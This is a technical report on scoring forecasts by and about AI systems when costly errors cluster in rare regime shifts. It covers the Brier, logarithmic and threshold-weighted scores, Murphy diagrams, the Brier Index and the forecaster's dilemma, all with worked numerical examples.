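# Evaluating AI forecasts when the costly errors concentrate in rare regime shifts

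## Forecasts, scores and regime shifts

Forecast evaluation measures how closely predictions match what later happened. Meteorologists developed many of its methods, which economists and psychologists adopted and researchers now apply to artificial intelligence. Evaluators usually score every forecast in a large set and average the scores. The average is a fair guide when all errors do about the same harm. With AI, however, much of the possible harm comes from a few abrupt changes, such as a sudden gain in what systems can do or a new kind of failure after deployment. A forecaster can earn a good average on hundreds of questions about periods when little changes and still miss these abrupt changes.

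### Who forecasts what

Forecasts about AI predict such things as when a system will pass some test, how many incidents companies will report, or how likely a catastrophe is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND sort forecasting methods into expert surveys, prediction markets, projections from computing power and extrapolation of trends. Language models drafted most of that text under human direction. It cites, for example, a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Many forecasts of this kind cannot be scored yet because their target dates have not arrived.

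This report covers both forecasts made by AI systems and forecasts about AI progress, because the same scores apply to both and the same abrupt changes can make both wrong. Forecasts made by AI systems can concern any subject. For example, a language model might read some background and state a probability that a government will fall, or a range for next month's inflation. The two kinds overlap when a language model forecasts the progress of language models.

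Much of the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, in which many people or programs answer the same questions and an organiser scores their forecasts once the outcomes are known. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the best-known tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, identified its most accurate participants and called them superforecasters. The project's successor runs a public forecasting platform, Good Judgment Open. Metaculus runs another, with a separate series for AI forecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with people. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) lists ForecastBench, the Metaculus series and a third project, Prophet Arena, as the main benchmarks that keep adding new questions.

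*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that recent studies usually use "superforecaster-level" to mean the pooled answer of a group of expert forecasters. That is a different standard from any one person's record, so the term needs some care when a developer applies it to a program. In the ForecastBench comparison, each person answered 20 questions drawn at random from 200, and the researchers combined the answers.

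### Forms of forecast and their scores

Suppose we want to forecast how many incidents an AI company will report next year. A probability forecast gives the chance of a yes-or-no event, such as a 10 percent chance of more than 100 incidents. A quantile forecast gives the value that corresponds to a chosen probability. For example, a 90th percentile of 100 means a 90 percent chance of 100 or fewer incidents, which is the same information as the probability forecast. A full distribution gives the probability $F(x)$ that the count will be at or below $x$, for every possible value of $x$, so we can use it to calculate any probability or quantile.

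For a yes-or-no event the commonest score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2$$

A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 1.

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

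$$\text{Log score} = -\ln(\text{probability given to the actual outcome})$$

An 80 percent forecast has a logarithmic score of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a near-certain forecast turns out wrong. If a forecaster gives 99 percent to an event that does not happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. At 99.9 percent, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the logarithmic score rises to 6.9. At 100 percent, the logarithmic score is infinite. For a continuous quantity, the logarithmic score uses only the forecast's probability density at the observed value, so it gives no credit for probability placed on nearby values.

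Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, so raw scores from the two platforms are not comparable. Scoring conventions also differ. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reverse the sign so that higher scores are better and sum the Brier score over all possible answers, which doubles its size for a yes-or-no question.

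Quantile forecasts call for the pinball loss. If $q$ is the forecast of the quantile at level $\tau$ (0.9 for the 90th percentile) and $y$ is the observed value, then

$$L_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

If the forecast 90th percentile is 100, an outcome of 120 gives a loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18, and an outcome of 80 gives a loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. This asymmetry makes the loss suitable for scoring quantile forecasts. Raising $q$ by one unit adds $1-\tau$ to the loss when the outcome lies below $q$ and subtracts $\tau$ when it lies above. On average, these effects cancel exactly when the outcome has probability $\tau$ of falling below $q$, which is the definition of the quantile.

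The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, handles a full distribution:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}$ equals 1 if the outcome is at or below $x$ and 0 otherwise, so the expression inside the integral is a Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most $x$", and the integral adds up these scores over every threshold. Suppose a forecast puts half its probability on 10 incidents and half on 20, and the company reports 10. Between 10 and 20, $F$ is 0.5 and $\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}$ is 1, so the CRPS is 0.5² × 10 = 2.5. A single-number forecast of 20 would have scored 10, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error. The score is in the units of the outcome, here incidents. It also equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all quantile levels. Weighting each threshold in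 the integral gives the threshold-weighted CRPS, which can make chosen regions, such as the upper tail, count for more.

Few human or machine forecasters write out a whole distribution. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) ask language models for five quantiles, the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, and join them with straight lines to compute the CRPS. This method is workable and takes little effort, but the quantiles don't show how the top tenth of the probability is spread above the 90th percentile.

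### Propriety and calibration

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. All four scores above are proper for the type of forecast they apply to. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. A forecaster who believes the probability is $b$ and reports $p$ expects to score

$$b(1-p)^2+(1-b)p^2=(p-b)^2+b(1-b)$$

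The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest at $p=b$.

Plausible scores can fail this test. If the penalty is the absolute difference between $p$ and the outcome, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70 percent expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent, so exaggerating lowers the expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the same fault in the linear score, which rewards the probability placed on what happened.

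A proper score guarantees that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities comes out ahead in the long run. But real forecasters are all imperfect to some degree, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders even with unlimited data. This can happen because the scores weight users' decisions differently. Each user has an action threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth taking, given its cost and the loss it prevents. Gneiting and Raftery set out a theorem, due to Mark Schervish, that a proper score for a yes-or-no event amounts to a weighted sum over users with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights a threshold $c$ in proportion to $1/(c(1-c))$, so someone who should act at a 1 percent risk counts about 25 times as much as someone who should act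 at 50 percent. A person guarding against a rare disaster usually has a threshold closer to 1 percent, so the choice of score is partly a judgement about whose decisions matter.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 20 percent chance, about 20 percent of them happen. About 90 percent of outcomes fall at or below a calibrated forecaster's 90th percentiles. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a general version for full distributions, which finds each outcome's position within its own forecast distribution, $F(y)$, and checks that these positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

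Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, and it is not enough to make them useful. A forecaster who announces a 20 percent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on one day in five, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Good forecasts must also separate the wet days from the dry ones, which is called resolution. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) includes both qualities in its prompt, which instructs language models to minimise their Brier scores and names calibration and resolution as the two components. The rain forecaster's calibration also rests entirely on the town's past weather, so it will fail if the climate changes and rain becomes more or less frequent.

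### What counts as a regime shift

A regime shift is a lasting change in the process that produces the outcomes, after which past patterns stop predicting well. Economists have argued for decades about whether recessions qualify. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, contrasts two views. On one, a recession is a run of unusually bad luck in an economy that works as it always does. On the other, different forces take over, as when falling demand and rising unemployment begin to feed each other. Hamilton's simplest model of the second view is

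$$y_t=m_{s_t}+\varepsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is growth in quarter $t$, $s_t$ says whether the economy is in expansion or recession, $m$ is average growth in that state, and $\varepsilon_t$ is ordinary noise. The state changes with fixed probabilities. In the official US chronology, 95 percent of expansion quarters lead to another expansion quarter, which implies an average expansion of about 20 quarters.

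The definition is ambiguous when applied to this model. The switching probabilities never change, so an economist who models expansions and recessions together is looking at one unchanged process. Someone who fits a trend to the last ten quarters of expansion faces a shift when a recession begins. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who claims that a regime has shifted should specify which process changed and over what period. "Lasting" then means long enough to spoil the forecasts in question, and the old regime may well return. Hamilton's framework also allows for permanent shifts.

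People often apply the term "regime shift" to events that do not meet the definition, such as a rare event in an unchanged process. Suppose an AI system has a constant one in 10,000 chance of failing dangerously on each run. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. A failure may do great harm, but the risk on the next run is still one in 10,000, so the old forecast is still right.

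For quantities, Lerch and colleagues define extreme events as observations in the tails of the underlying population. A population with heavy tails will produce some enormous values without changing. Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, show how to distinguish such a draw from a shift in the distribution by waiting for the next outcomes. If draws are independent and the variance is finite, a value at least ten standard deviations from the mean has a probability of at most 1 in 100 whatever the shape of the distribution, and two in a row have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. After a shift in the mean, outcomes cluster around the new mean, so values that were once very rare become common. The first observation can look the same in both cases, which is a problem for anyone who must act quickly.

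Surprise is different again, because it depends on what someone believed. Ordinary outcomes surprise a person with a poor model, and a regime shift can happen on a published date. The United States licensed a measles vaccine in March 1963, which permanently changed the process that generates measles cases, but a forecaster who read the news had no reason to be surprised.

### Three test cases

When an exponentially rising pandemic wave turns, whether that is a regime shift depends on the cause. *Epidemiological waves* (Harvey, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens without mitigation. As people become immune, each infected person infects fewer others, and cases decline once the average falls below one. The underlying process has not changed, and a standard epidemic model includes the peak from the start. In the COVID-19 waves, government restrictions and people's own caution, which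 such models leave out, altered transmission. Those turns were regime shifts if the new behaviour lasted long enough to matter for the forecast. Merrill and colleagues use "regime change" more loosely. Their simulated epidemics include a public-health intervention and fit the strict definition, but they also study measles seasons from before the vaccine, when outbreaks peaked and fell through their natural dynamics. A forecaster who merely extends the rising curve makes the same mistake in both settings. A better epidemic model can fix the error for measles, but in the simulated epidemics the forecaster also has to anticipate the intervention.

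Steady exponential growth can be mistaken for a regime shift when it reaches a milestone earlier than a linear forecast predicted. Suppose the time horizon of AI systems, the length of task they complete at a given success rate, is one hour and doubles every six months. It reaches 16 hours after two years. An observer who expected one extra hour every six months would have predicted that this would take seven and a half years, and might well report a sudden break even though the growth rate never changed. A regime shift would be a lasting change in the doubling time, say from six months to three.

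A sudden jump in a benchmark score is the hardest of the three cases because it can have several causes. One is the scale itself. Scores run from 0 to 100 percent, and if they follow the usual S-shaped curve, equal steps in underlying ability can take a system from 2 percent to 12 and then to 50. Someone may also have changed the test or how it is run, in which case the shift is in the measurement. Or ability itself may have jumped. Even then, Hendry and Mizon's analysis shows that whether this counts as a shift depends on what the forecaster was predicting. A single unusually large gain that is not reversed is an extreme value in the series of gains but a shift in the series of levels. If later gains return to their old size, a forecast of the yearly improvement is still sound, while a forecast of the level that ignores the jump will stay too low. If the gains stay large, the pace of progress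 has also shifted, which only later systems' scores can show.

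## How an average score hides failure at a shift

### Two forecasters and one precaution

Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a regime shift will happen in a particular area within a year, and 5 of them resolve yes. Forecaster A gives every question a 1 percent chance, and Forecaster B gives every question a 5 percent chance. Only B is calibrated, but neither can tell which areas will shift.

A's Brier score is 0.9801 (0.99²) on each shift and 0.0001 (0.01²) on each of the 95 quiet questions, for an average of 0.0491. B scores 0.9025 and 0.0025, for an average of 0.0475. On the logarithmic score, A gets 4.61 on a shift and 0.010 on a quiet question, and B gets 3.00 and 0.051.

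Suppose someone using the forecasts can take a precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 40 if the shift happens. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 40 times the probability of a shift, so the precaution is worth taking when that probability is above the user's action threshold of 1/40, or 2.5 percent. A user who trusts A never acts and loses 40 on each of the five shifts, 200 in all, while a user who trusts B acts every time and spends 100.

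| | A (always 1%) | B (always 5%) | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.0491 | 0.0475 | 3% higher |
| Average logarithmic score | 0.240 | 0.199 | 21% higher |
| Total cost to the user | 200 | 100 | 100% higher |

The Brier gap is small because most of each score is the term $b(1-b)$ from the proof of propriety, which does not depend on the forecast. With $b$ at 5 percent, this term adds 0.0475 to the score of everyone who can't tell the questions apart. A's mistake adds only 0.04², or 0.0016. An underestimate of a rare event's probability is always small in absolute terms, even if it is off by a factor of five, and squaring makes it smaller still.

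A larger set of questions can reverse the ranking. Suppose the 100 questions belong to a tournament of 1,000, and on the other 900 A knows the exact probabilities while B is off by 1.5 percentage points each time. B's errors on those 900 add an expected 0.015² × 900, or about 0.20, to B's total Brier score, while A's failure on the shift questions adds only 0.16 to A's total. A can therefore expect to win the tournament, even though following A's advice costs twice as much as following B's if little depends on the other 900 questions.

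### Finley's tornadoes

Meteorologists had this problem in the 1880s with a cruder score, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*. From March to May 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps predicted, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. He predicted a tornado in 100 of his 2,803 forecasts and was right 28 times. In the other 2,703 he predicted no tornado and was wrong 23 times. Finley measured success by the percentage of correct forecasts, which was 96.6 percent overall.

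Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right on 98.2 percent of occasions without studying the weather. Gilbert proposed leaving out the correct forecasts of "no tornado." His simpler measure divides the 28 hits by the 123 occasions on which Finley predicted a tornado or one occurred, which gives 0.228. Subtracting the hits that random guessing would produce from both numbers lowers the score to 0.216. The logician C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley predicted, 28 of 51, and subtracted the share of quiet occasions on which he raised a false alarm, 72 of 2,752, which gives 0.523. Always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero on all three measures.

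Peirce also wrote down a formula for the average profit per forecast, which Murphy thinks may be the first analytical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth. The costs from the two-forecaster example show why profit matters. If a warning costs 1 and prevents a loss of 40, Finley's forecasts cost 1,020, with 100 for the warnings and 920 for the 23 missed tornadoes. Never warning costs 2,040 and always warning costs 2,803. Finley's forecasts were less accurate than a constant "no tornado", but they would have cost half as much. They would have beaten both constant policies for anyone with an action threshold between about 0.9 and 28 percent. Tornadoes are rare events rather than regime shifts, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

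### Scores as sums over thresholds

We need each user's loss before we can turn Schervish's weighted sum over users into a formula. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) starts with Alice, who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She loses 1 if she carries it in the rain, 2 if she carries it on a dry day, 4 if rain catches her without it, and nothing if she leaves it at home on a dry day. She loses at least 1 in the rain whatever she does, so we can subtract that 1 without affecting her decision. This leaves a regret of 2 for carrying the umbrella needlessly and 3 for being caught without it. Her threshold is the regret for acting needlessly divided by the sum of the two regrets, which is 2/5, or 40 percent. In the precaution example the regrets are 1 and 39, which gives 1/40 again.

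The sum of the two regrets is the stakes of the decision. Dividing by the stakes puts all decisions on one scale, where a user with threshold $c$ loses $c$ by acting needlessly and $1-c$ by failing to act:

$$\ell_c(p,y)=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } y=0 \text{ and } p>c\\ 1-c & \text{if } y=1 \text{ and } p\le c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Schervish proved the theorem in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Apart from some technical exceptions, it gives every proper score for a yes-or-no event the form

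$$S(p,y)=\int_0^1 \ell_c(p,y)\,w(c)\,dc$$

The weight $w(c)$ can be any function that is never negative. If the event does not happen, a forecast of $p$ causes losses only for users with thresholds below $p$, who acted for nothing. If it happens, the losses fall on users with thresholds of $p$ or more. So

$$S(p,0)=\int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc,\qquad S(p,1)=\int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc$$

Differentiating both with respect to $p$ recovers the weight from the score:

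$$w(p)=\frac{S'(p,0)}{p}=-\frac{S'(p,1)}{1-p}$$

For the Brier score, $S(p,0)=p^2$ has slope $2p$, so the weight is 2 at every threshold. For the logarithmic score, $S(p,0)=-\ln(1-p)$ has slope $1/(1-p)$, so the weight is $1/(p(1-p))$. In both cases, $S(p,1)$ gives the same weight. For the absolute error, $S(p,0)$ gives a weight of $1/p$ but $S(p,1)$ gives $1/(1-p)$, so no set of users corresponds to that score. This is another way to see that it is improper.

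Users with thresholds below 1 percent act on both forecasts, and users with thresholds of 5 percent or more act on neither, so A's error harms only the users in between. Their average regret per question is $0.05(1-c)$ if they follow A and $0.95c$ if they follow B, a difference of $0.05-c$. Integrating this difference from 1 to 5 percent with the Brier weight of 2 gives 0.0016, the gap in the table. The gap is small because this range covers only 4 percent of all thresholds and gets only 4 percent of the weight in the Brier score. The logarithmic score gives a threshold of 2.5 percent about ten times the weight of a threshold of 50 percent, and the same integral with its weights is 0.041.

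### Choosing the weights

An evaluator who knows something about the users' stakes can set weights to match them instead of accepting either set. In Levinstein's account, the right weight for a threshold is the chance that a decision with that threshold will arise, multiplied by its expected stakes. Suppose a company expects to use a forecaster for 900 routine decisions, each with a threshold of 50 percent and stakes of 1, and for 100 precautions, each with a threshold of 2.5 percent and stakes of 40. The routine decisions get a relative weight of 900 and the precautions get 4,000, even though the precautions are much rarer.

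If only one threshold matters, the loss $\ell_c$ at that threshold can serve as the score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that this score is proper but not strictly proper, because two forecasts on the same side of the threshold always get the same score. For example, it treats forecasts of 3 percent and 90 percent alike if the threshold is 2.5 percent, since the user would act on both. Finley's percentage of correct forecasts is equivalent to this kind of score with a threshold of 50 percent, so it is the right measure for someone for whom a false alarm is exactly as bad as a miss.

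Accuracy is still the usual measure in machine learning. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences for *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. Fewer than 15 percent used a proper score such as the Brier or logarithmic score.

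Flores and colleagues propose a compromise for users who know their threshold only roughly. The evaluator picks a plausible range from $a$ to $b$ and gives every threshold inside it equal weight and every threshold outside it none. Up to a constant factor, the resulting score is

$$S_{[a,b]}(p,y)=\big(y-\text{clip}(p)\big)^2-\big(y-\text{clip}(y)\big)^2$$

where "clip" raises any number below $a$ to $a$ and lowers any number above $b$ to $b$. With a range of 2 to 4 percent, A's 1 percent becomes 2 percent and B's 5 percent becomes 4 percent. A then averages 0.00194 and B 0.00114, so A's score is 70 percent worse instead of 3 percent worse.

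In a medical example, the range of thresholds changed which model was best. Doctors often recommend the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer when a patient's risk is high enough, but guidelines have put the threshold at 1.66, 2 or 3 percent. Flores and colleagues compared several risk models, including one they had trained for a 2 percent threshold. This model was clearly the worst over all thresholds, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but it was the best between 1.66 and 3 percent, with a bounded score of 0.000545 against 0.000662.

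The analysis assumes that the event is equally common in training and in use, which a regime shift can make false. Better weights make the score reflect the right decisions, but they can't show how a model that did well at a 3 percent base rate will perform when the rate rises to 20 percent.

### Murphy diagrams

An evaluator often doesn't know the users' thresholds, or has many users with different ones. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, suggest plotting the average loss $\ell_c$ at every threshold instead of reducing it to one number. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist who drew similar diagrams in the 1970s. The area under a forecaster's curve is half the Brier score.

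The curves for A and B coincide up to a threshold of 1 percent, where both equal 0.0095. A's curve then jumps to 0.0495 and declines slowly, while B's climbs steadily until the two meet at 0.0475 at a threshold of 5 percent, after which they are identical. The failure barely shows in the average, but it appears in the diagram as a tall spike, and a reader can see that it affects people who act at thresholds between 1 and 5 percent.

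B's curve never lies above A's, so B is at least as good as A under every proper score. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance. The Brier score therefore ranked the two forecasters correctly and was misleading only about the size of the difference between them.

Curves often cross, and when they do, the ranking depends on the weights. Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for ten forecasters who had each given probabilities for 21 events, in artificial data modelled on a real tournament. One forecaster dominated another in only three of the 45 pairs. One forecaster had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but another was best between 2 and 4 percent. Anyone who used the overall ranking to choose a forecaster for decisions about cheap precautions against serious harm would have chosen the wrong one.

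They also compared two sources of US recession forecasts over 186 quarters, a survey of professional forecasters and a statistical model based on interest rates. For forecasts of the current quarter, the survey had the lower loss at every threshold. The 95 percent confidence bands for the difference in loss excluded zero only at low thresholds, so the evidence for the survey was strongest for people who should act on a small risk. That comparison used decades of data, and with only five shifts the bands would be very wide. The number of questions needed to separate two forecasters is a separate problem.

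### Brier and logarithmic scores at low probabilities

Because of its equal weights, the Brier score can favor a forecaster who rules out a rare event over one who overestimates its probability. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) considers an event that happens one time in ten. A forecaster who always says 0 percent gets a better average score than one who always says 25 percent. Jewson calls the zero forecast a disaster, since it rules out something that happens fairly often, and wants meteorologists to abandon the score. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show more generally that for an event with a true probability below one half, a forecast of zero beats any forecast above twice that probability. The score uses squared error, and zero is closer to the true probability than those forecasts are. One of their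 examples uses a true probability of 0.1 percent, comparable to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 earthquake there.

Jewson says his case rests on intuition, but action thresholds provide a firmer one. On the earlier 100 questions, a forecaster who always says 0 percent gets a Brier score of 0.0500, slightly better than the 0.0511 for one who always says 11 percent. In a Murphy diagram, the 11 percent forecast is better at every threshold below 5 percent and worse between 5 and 11 percent. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so the slightly wider upper range gives the zero forecast the better score. But a user with a threshold of 2.5 percent loses 200 by trusting the zero forecast and pays 100 by trusting the other. The logarithmic score gives the zero forecast an infinite penalty.

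The logarithmic score also penalizes underestimates of a small probability more than overestimates of the same size. When the true rate is 5 percent, forecasts of 1 percent and 9 percent each add 0.0016 to the Brier score, but they add 0.041 and 0.011 to the logarithmic score, making the penalty for the underestimate 3.6 times as large. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that when two forecasts miss the truth by the same amount in opposite directions, the less confident one gets the better logarithmic score. For rare shifts, the less confident forecast is the higher one. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may be the right choice for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths.

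Another argument for the logarithmic score comes from gambling. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) connects the score to Kelly betting, in which a gambler stakes the fraction of their money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. The expected growth rate equals the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores. A's error is very large by this measure. If A offered odds based on a 1 percent chance and B bet on each of the 100 questions in turn, B would stake about 4 percent of the current bankroll each time. B would lose 95 bets and win the other 5, multiplying the bankroll by five with each win, and finish with about 62 times the original sum.

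A drawback of the logarithmic score is that one confident miss can outweigh all the other forecasts. Suppose B gives one of the five shifts a chance of one in a million instead of 5 percent. That question alone now contributes 13.8 to the total, and B's average rises from 0.199 to 0.307, much worse than A's 0.240. Yet B's user pays 99 for precautions and loses 40 once, for a total of 139, compared with 200 for A's user. The Brier score ranks the two correctly for this user, but the logarithmic score does not. Serafini and colleagues mention the same complaint about likelihood-based comparisons of earthquake forecasts, which a few observations can unduly influence.

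A defender of the logarithmic score can reply that the blunder was that bad for someone. People who trust a forecast of one in a million will skip even a precaution that costs a ten-thousandth of the loss it prevents. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the score for those who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. This reply works only if such people exist. In Levinstein's example of the chance that a house will burn down within a year, the difference between 1 percent and 0.01 percent matters a great deal to an owner considering insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million hardly matters. The logarithmic weights fit the owner's decisions down to some probability, below which they are much too heavy.

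Tiny probabilities are also hard to elicit. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for tournaments on threats to humanity's survival, cites psychological research showing that people exaggerate near-zero probabilities when a question draws attention to them and otherwise tend to ignore them. If forecasters can't reliably tell one in ten thousand from one in a million, the logarithmic score will turn that noise into large differences between their scores. This matters for exercises like the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked for probabilities of catastrophe.

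The proposal nevertheless favours the logarithmic score, because a forecaster who calls something impossible should not be able to recover when it happens. To make probabilities easier to elicit, it suggests breaking a compound event into conditional steps, so that forecasters rarely have to state a very small probability directly. This helps, but errors in the steps multiply, so someone who doubles the right probability at each of four steps ends up 16 times too high.

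A floor under the forecasts deals with both objections fairly well. If the evaluator treats anything below 0.1 percent as 0.1 percent, the penalty for B's blunder is 6.9 instead of 13.8, and B's average of 0.238 is slightly better than A's again. Flores and colleagues' bounded logarithmic score works this way. The drawback is that forecasts below the floor all get the same score, so the evaluator should set the floor below the lowest threshold at which anyone would act. For rare shifts with poorly known costs, a logarithmic score with such a floor seems a better default than the Brier score.

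Some people would go further and penalise underestimates of catastrophic risk more heavily than overestimates, even if the score is then no longer proper. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* rejects this because it would reward forecasters for exaggerating and damage their long-run credibility. It would instead have policymakers account for the unequal harms of the two errors once they have honest forecasts. Penalising missed disasters heavily conflicts with propriety less than it seems to. In the threshold representation, any non-negative weights give a proper score, so an evaluator can penalise missed disasters heavily by putting most of the weight on low thresholds, and honest reporting is still the best policy.

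### The Brier Index

In early 2026 ForecastBench began to report a new number on its leaderboard. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, explain that few people know what to make of a Brier score of 0.086, because its units are squared probabilities. Their Brier Index takes the square root and reverses the scale:

$$\text{Brier Index}=\left(1-\sqrt{\text{average Brier score}}\right)\times 100\%$$

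On this index, perfect foresight scores 100 percent and always forecasting 50 percent scores 50 percent. The superforecasters on the leaderboard scored 70.6 percent at the time, and the best language models scored 67.9 percent. A forecaster would score 70.6 percent by giving a probability of 70.6 percent to every event that happened and 29.4 percent to every event that did not, so the score is not the percentage of correct answers.

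The original post claimed that the index was strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Readers objected, and a correction appeared on 5 March 2026. Rescaling a proper score or adding a constant to it keeps it proper, but taking its square root may not, because propriety concerns the expected score, and the expected value of a square root is generally not the square root of the expected value. With a single question, the index reduces to the absolute error, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. Levinstein had noted in 2017 that the square root of summed squared errors fails in the same way.

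Kučinskas and colleagues argue that the fault does little harm in practice. They calculate that with ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70 percent, the forecast that maximises the expected index is already very close to 70 percent. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions, and it takes the square root only after averaging, so the leaderboard order doesn't change.

The reassurance is weaker for rare events. With ten independent questions that each have a 5 percent chance, a forecaster gets the best expected index by reporting 0 percent, because there is a 60 percent chance that none of the events will happen and the index will be perfect. With 100 such questions, the best report is about 4.4 percent, so the incentive to exaggerate is mostly gone. But this assumes the questions are independent. If one regime shift would make all 100 resolve yes together, they amount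 to a single question, and the best report is again zero. The paper acknowledges that many questions are not independent and relies on ForecastBench's wide range of subjects and time horizons to limit the problem.

Comparing forecasters with each other can mislead in a similar way. Serafini and colleagues examined the parimutuel gambling score, which seismologists had used to rank earthquake forecasts against a reference forecast. When the true probability is 0.1 percent and the reference forecast is 0.4 percent, forecasting zero has a higher expected score than forecasting 0.1 percent.

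For the two forecasters at the start of this section, the Brier Index is 77.8 percent for A and 78.2 percent for B. These percentages are easier to read than the Brier scores of 0.0491 and 0.0475, but they are no better at showing that A's advice costs twice as much as B's.

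## Why forecasts should not be scored only on the shifts that happened

Scoring forecasts only on the shifts that happened rewards forecasters who always predict a shift. An evaluator might still score this way because questions where no shift occurred dominate the average. For Finley's forecasts, only the 51 occasions on which a tornado occurred would count. A forecaster who predicted a tornado every time would get all 51 right, and the 2,752 false alarms would not affect the score.

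The problem remains when forecasters give probabilities. If a forecast of probability $p$ counts only when the event happens, its Brier score is $(1-p)^2$ and its logarithmic score is $-\ln p$. Lower is better for both, so the best report is always 100 percent, whatever the forecaster believes. Suppose a Forecaster C gives 100 percent on each of the earlier 100 questions, five of which had shifts. On those five, C has a perfect Brier score of 0, against 0.9025 for B and 0.9801 for A. On all 100 questions, C averages 0.95, which is 20 times B's score. The restricted score correctly ranks B above A, but it would rank any forecaster who gave higher probabilities above one who gave lower ones.

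Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. People mostly discuss forecasts after a disaster, when an honest forecaster of rare events is bound to look bad. Their starkest example is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter, after a trial over the failure to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 and upheld a reduced sentence for the official. If, in the days before the disaster, the chance of a large earthquake was about 0.1 percent, a scientist who gave that figure would have been right about the risk but still seemed negligent afterwards.

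### Weighting a score by the outcome

The binary case is an instance of a general result, which Lerch and colleagues credit to Gneiting and Ranjan. Take any proper score $S_0(F,y)$ for a forecast $F$ and an outcome $y$, and multiply it by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome. Suppose the outcome really has density $g$. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting the density

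$$h(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{c},\qquad c=\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz$$

which is the true density multiplied by the weight and rescaled so that it integrates to 1. For the proof, assume the weight is never negative and $c$ is positive and finite, and write out the expected score:

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[w(Y)\,S_0(F,Y)\big]=\int S_0(F,y)\,w(y)\,g(y)\,dy=c\int S_0(F,y)\,h(y)\,dy=c\,\mathbb{E}_h\big[S_0(F,Y)\big]$$

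The constant $c$ doesn't depend on the report. The remaining factor is the expected score of $F$ when outcomes follow $h$, and because $S_0$ is proper, reporting $h$ minimizes it. If $S_0$ is strictly proper, every other report has a worse expected score. This includes the honest report, unless the weight is constant wherever $g$ is positive.

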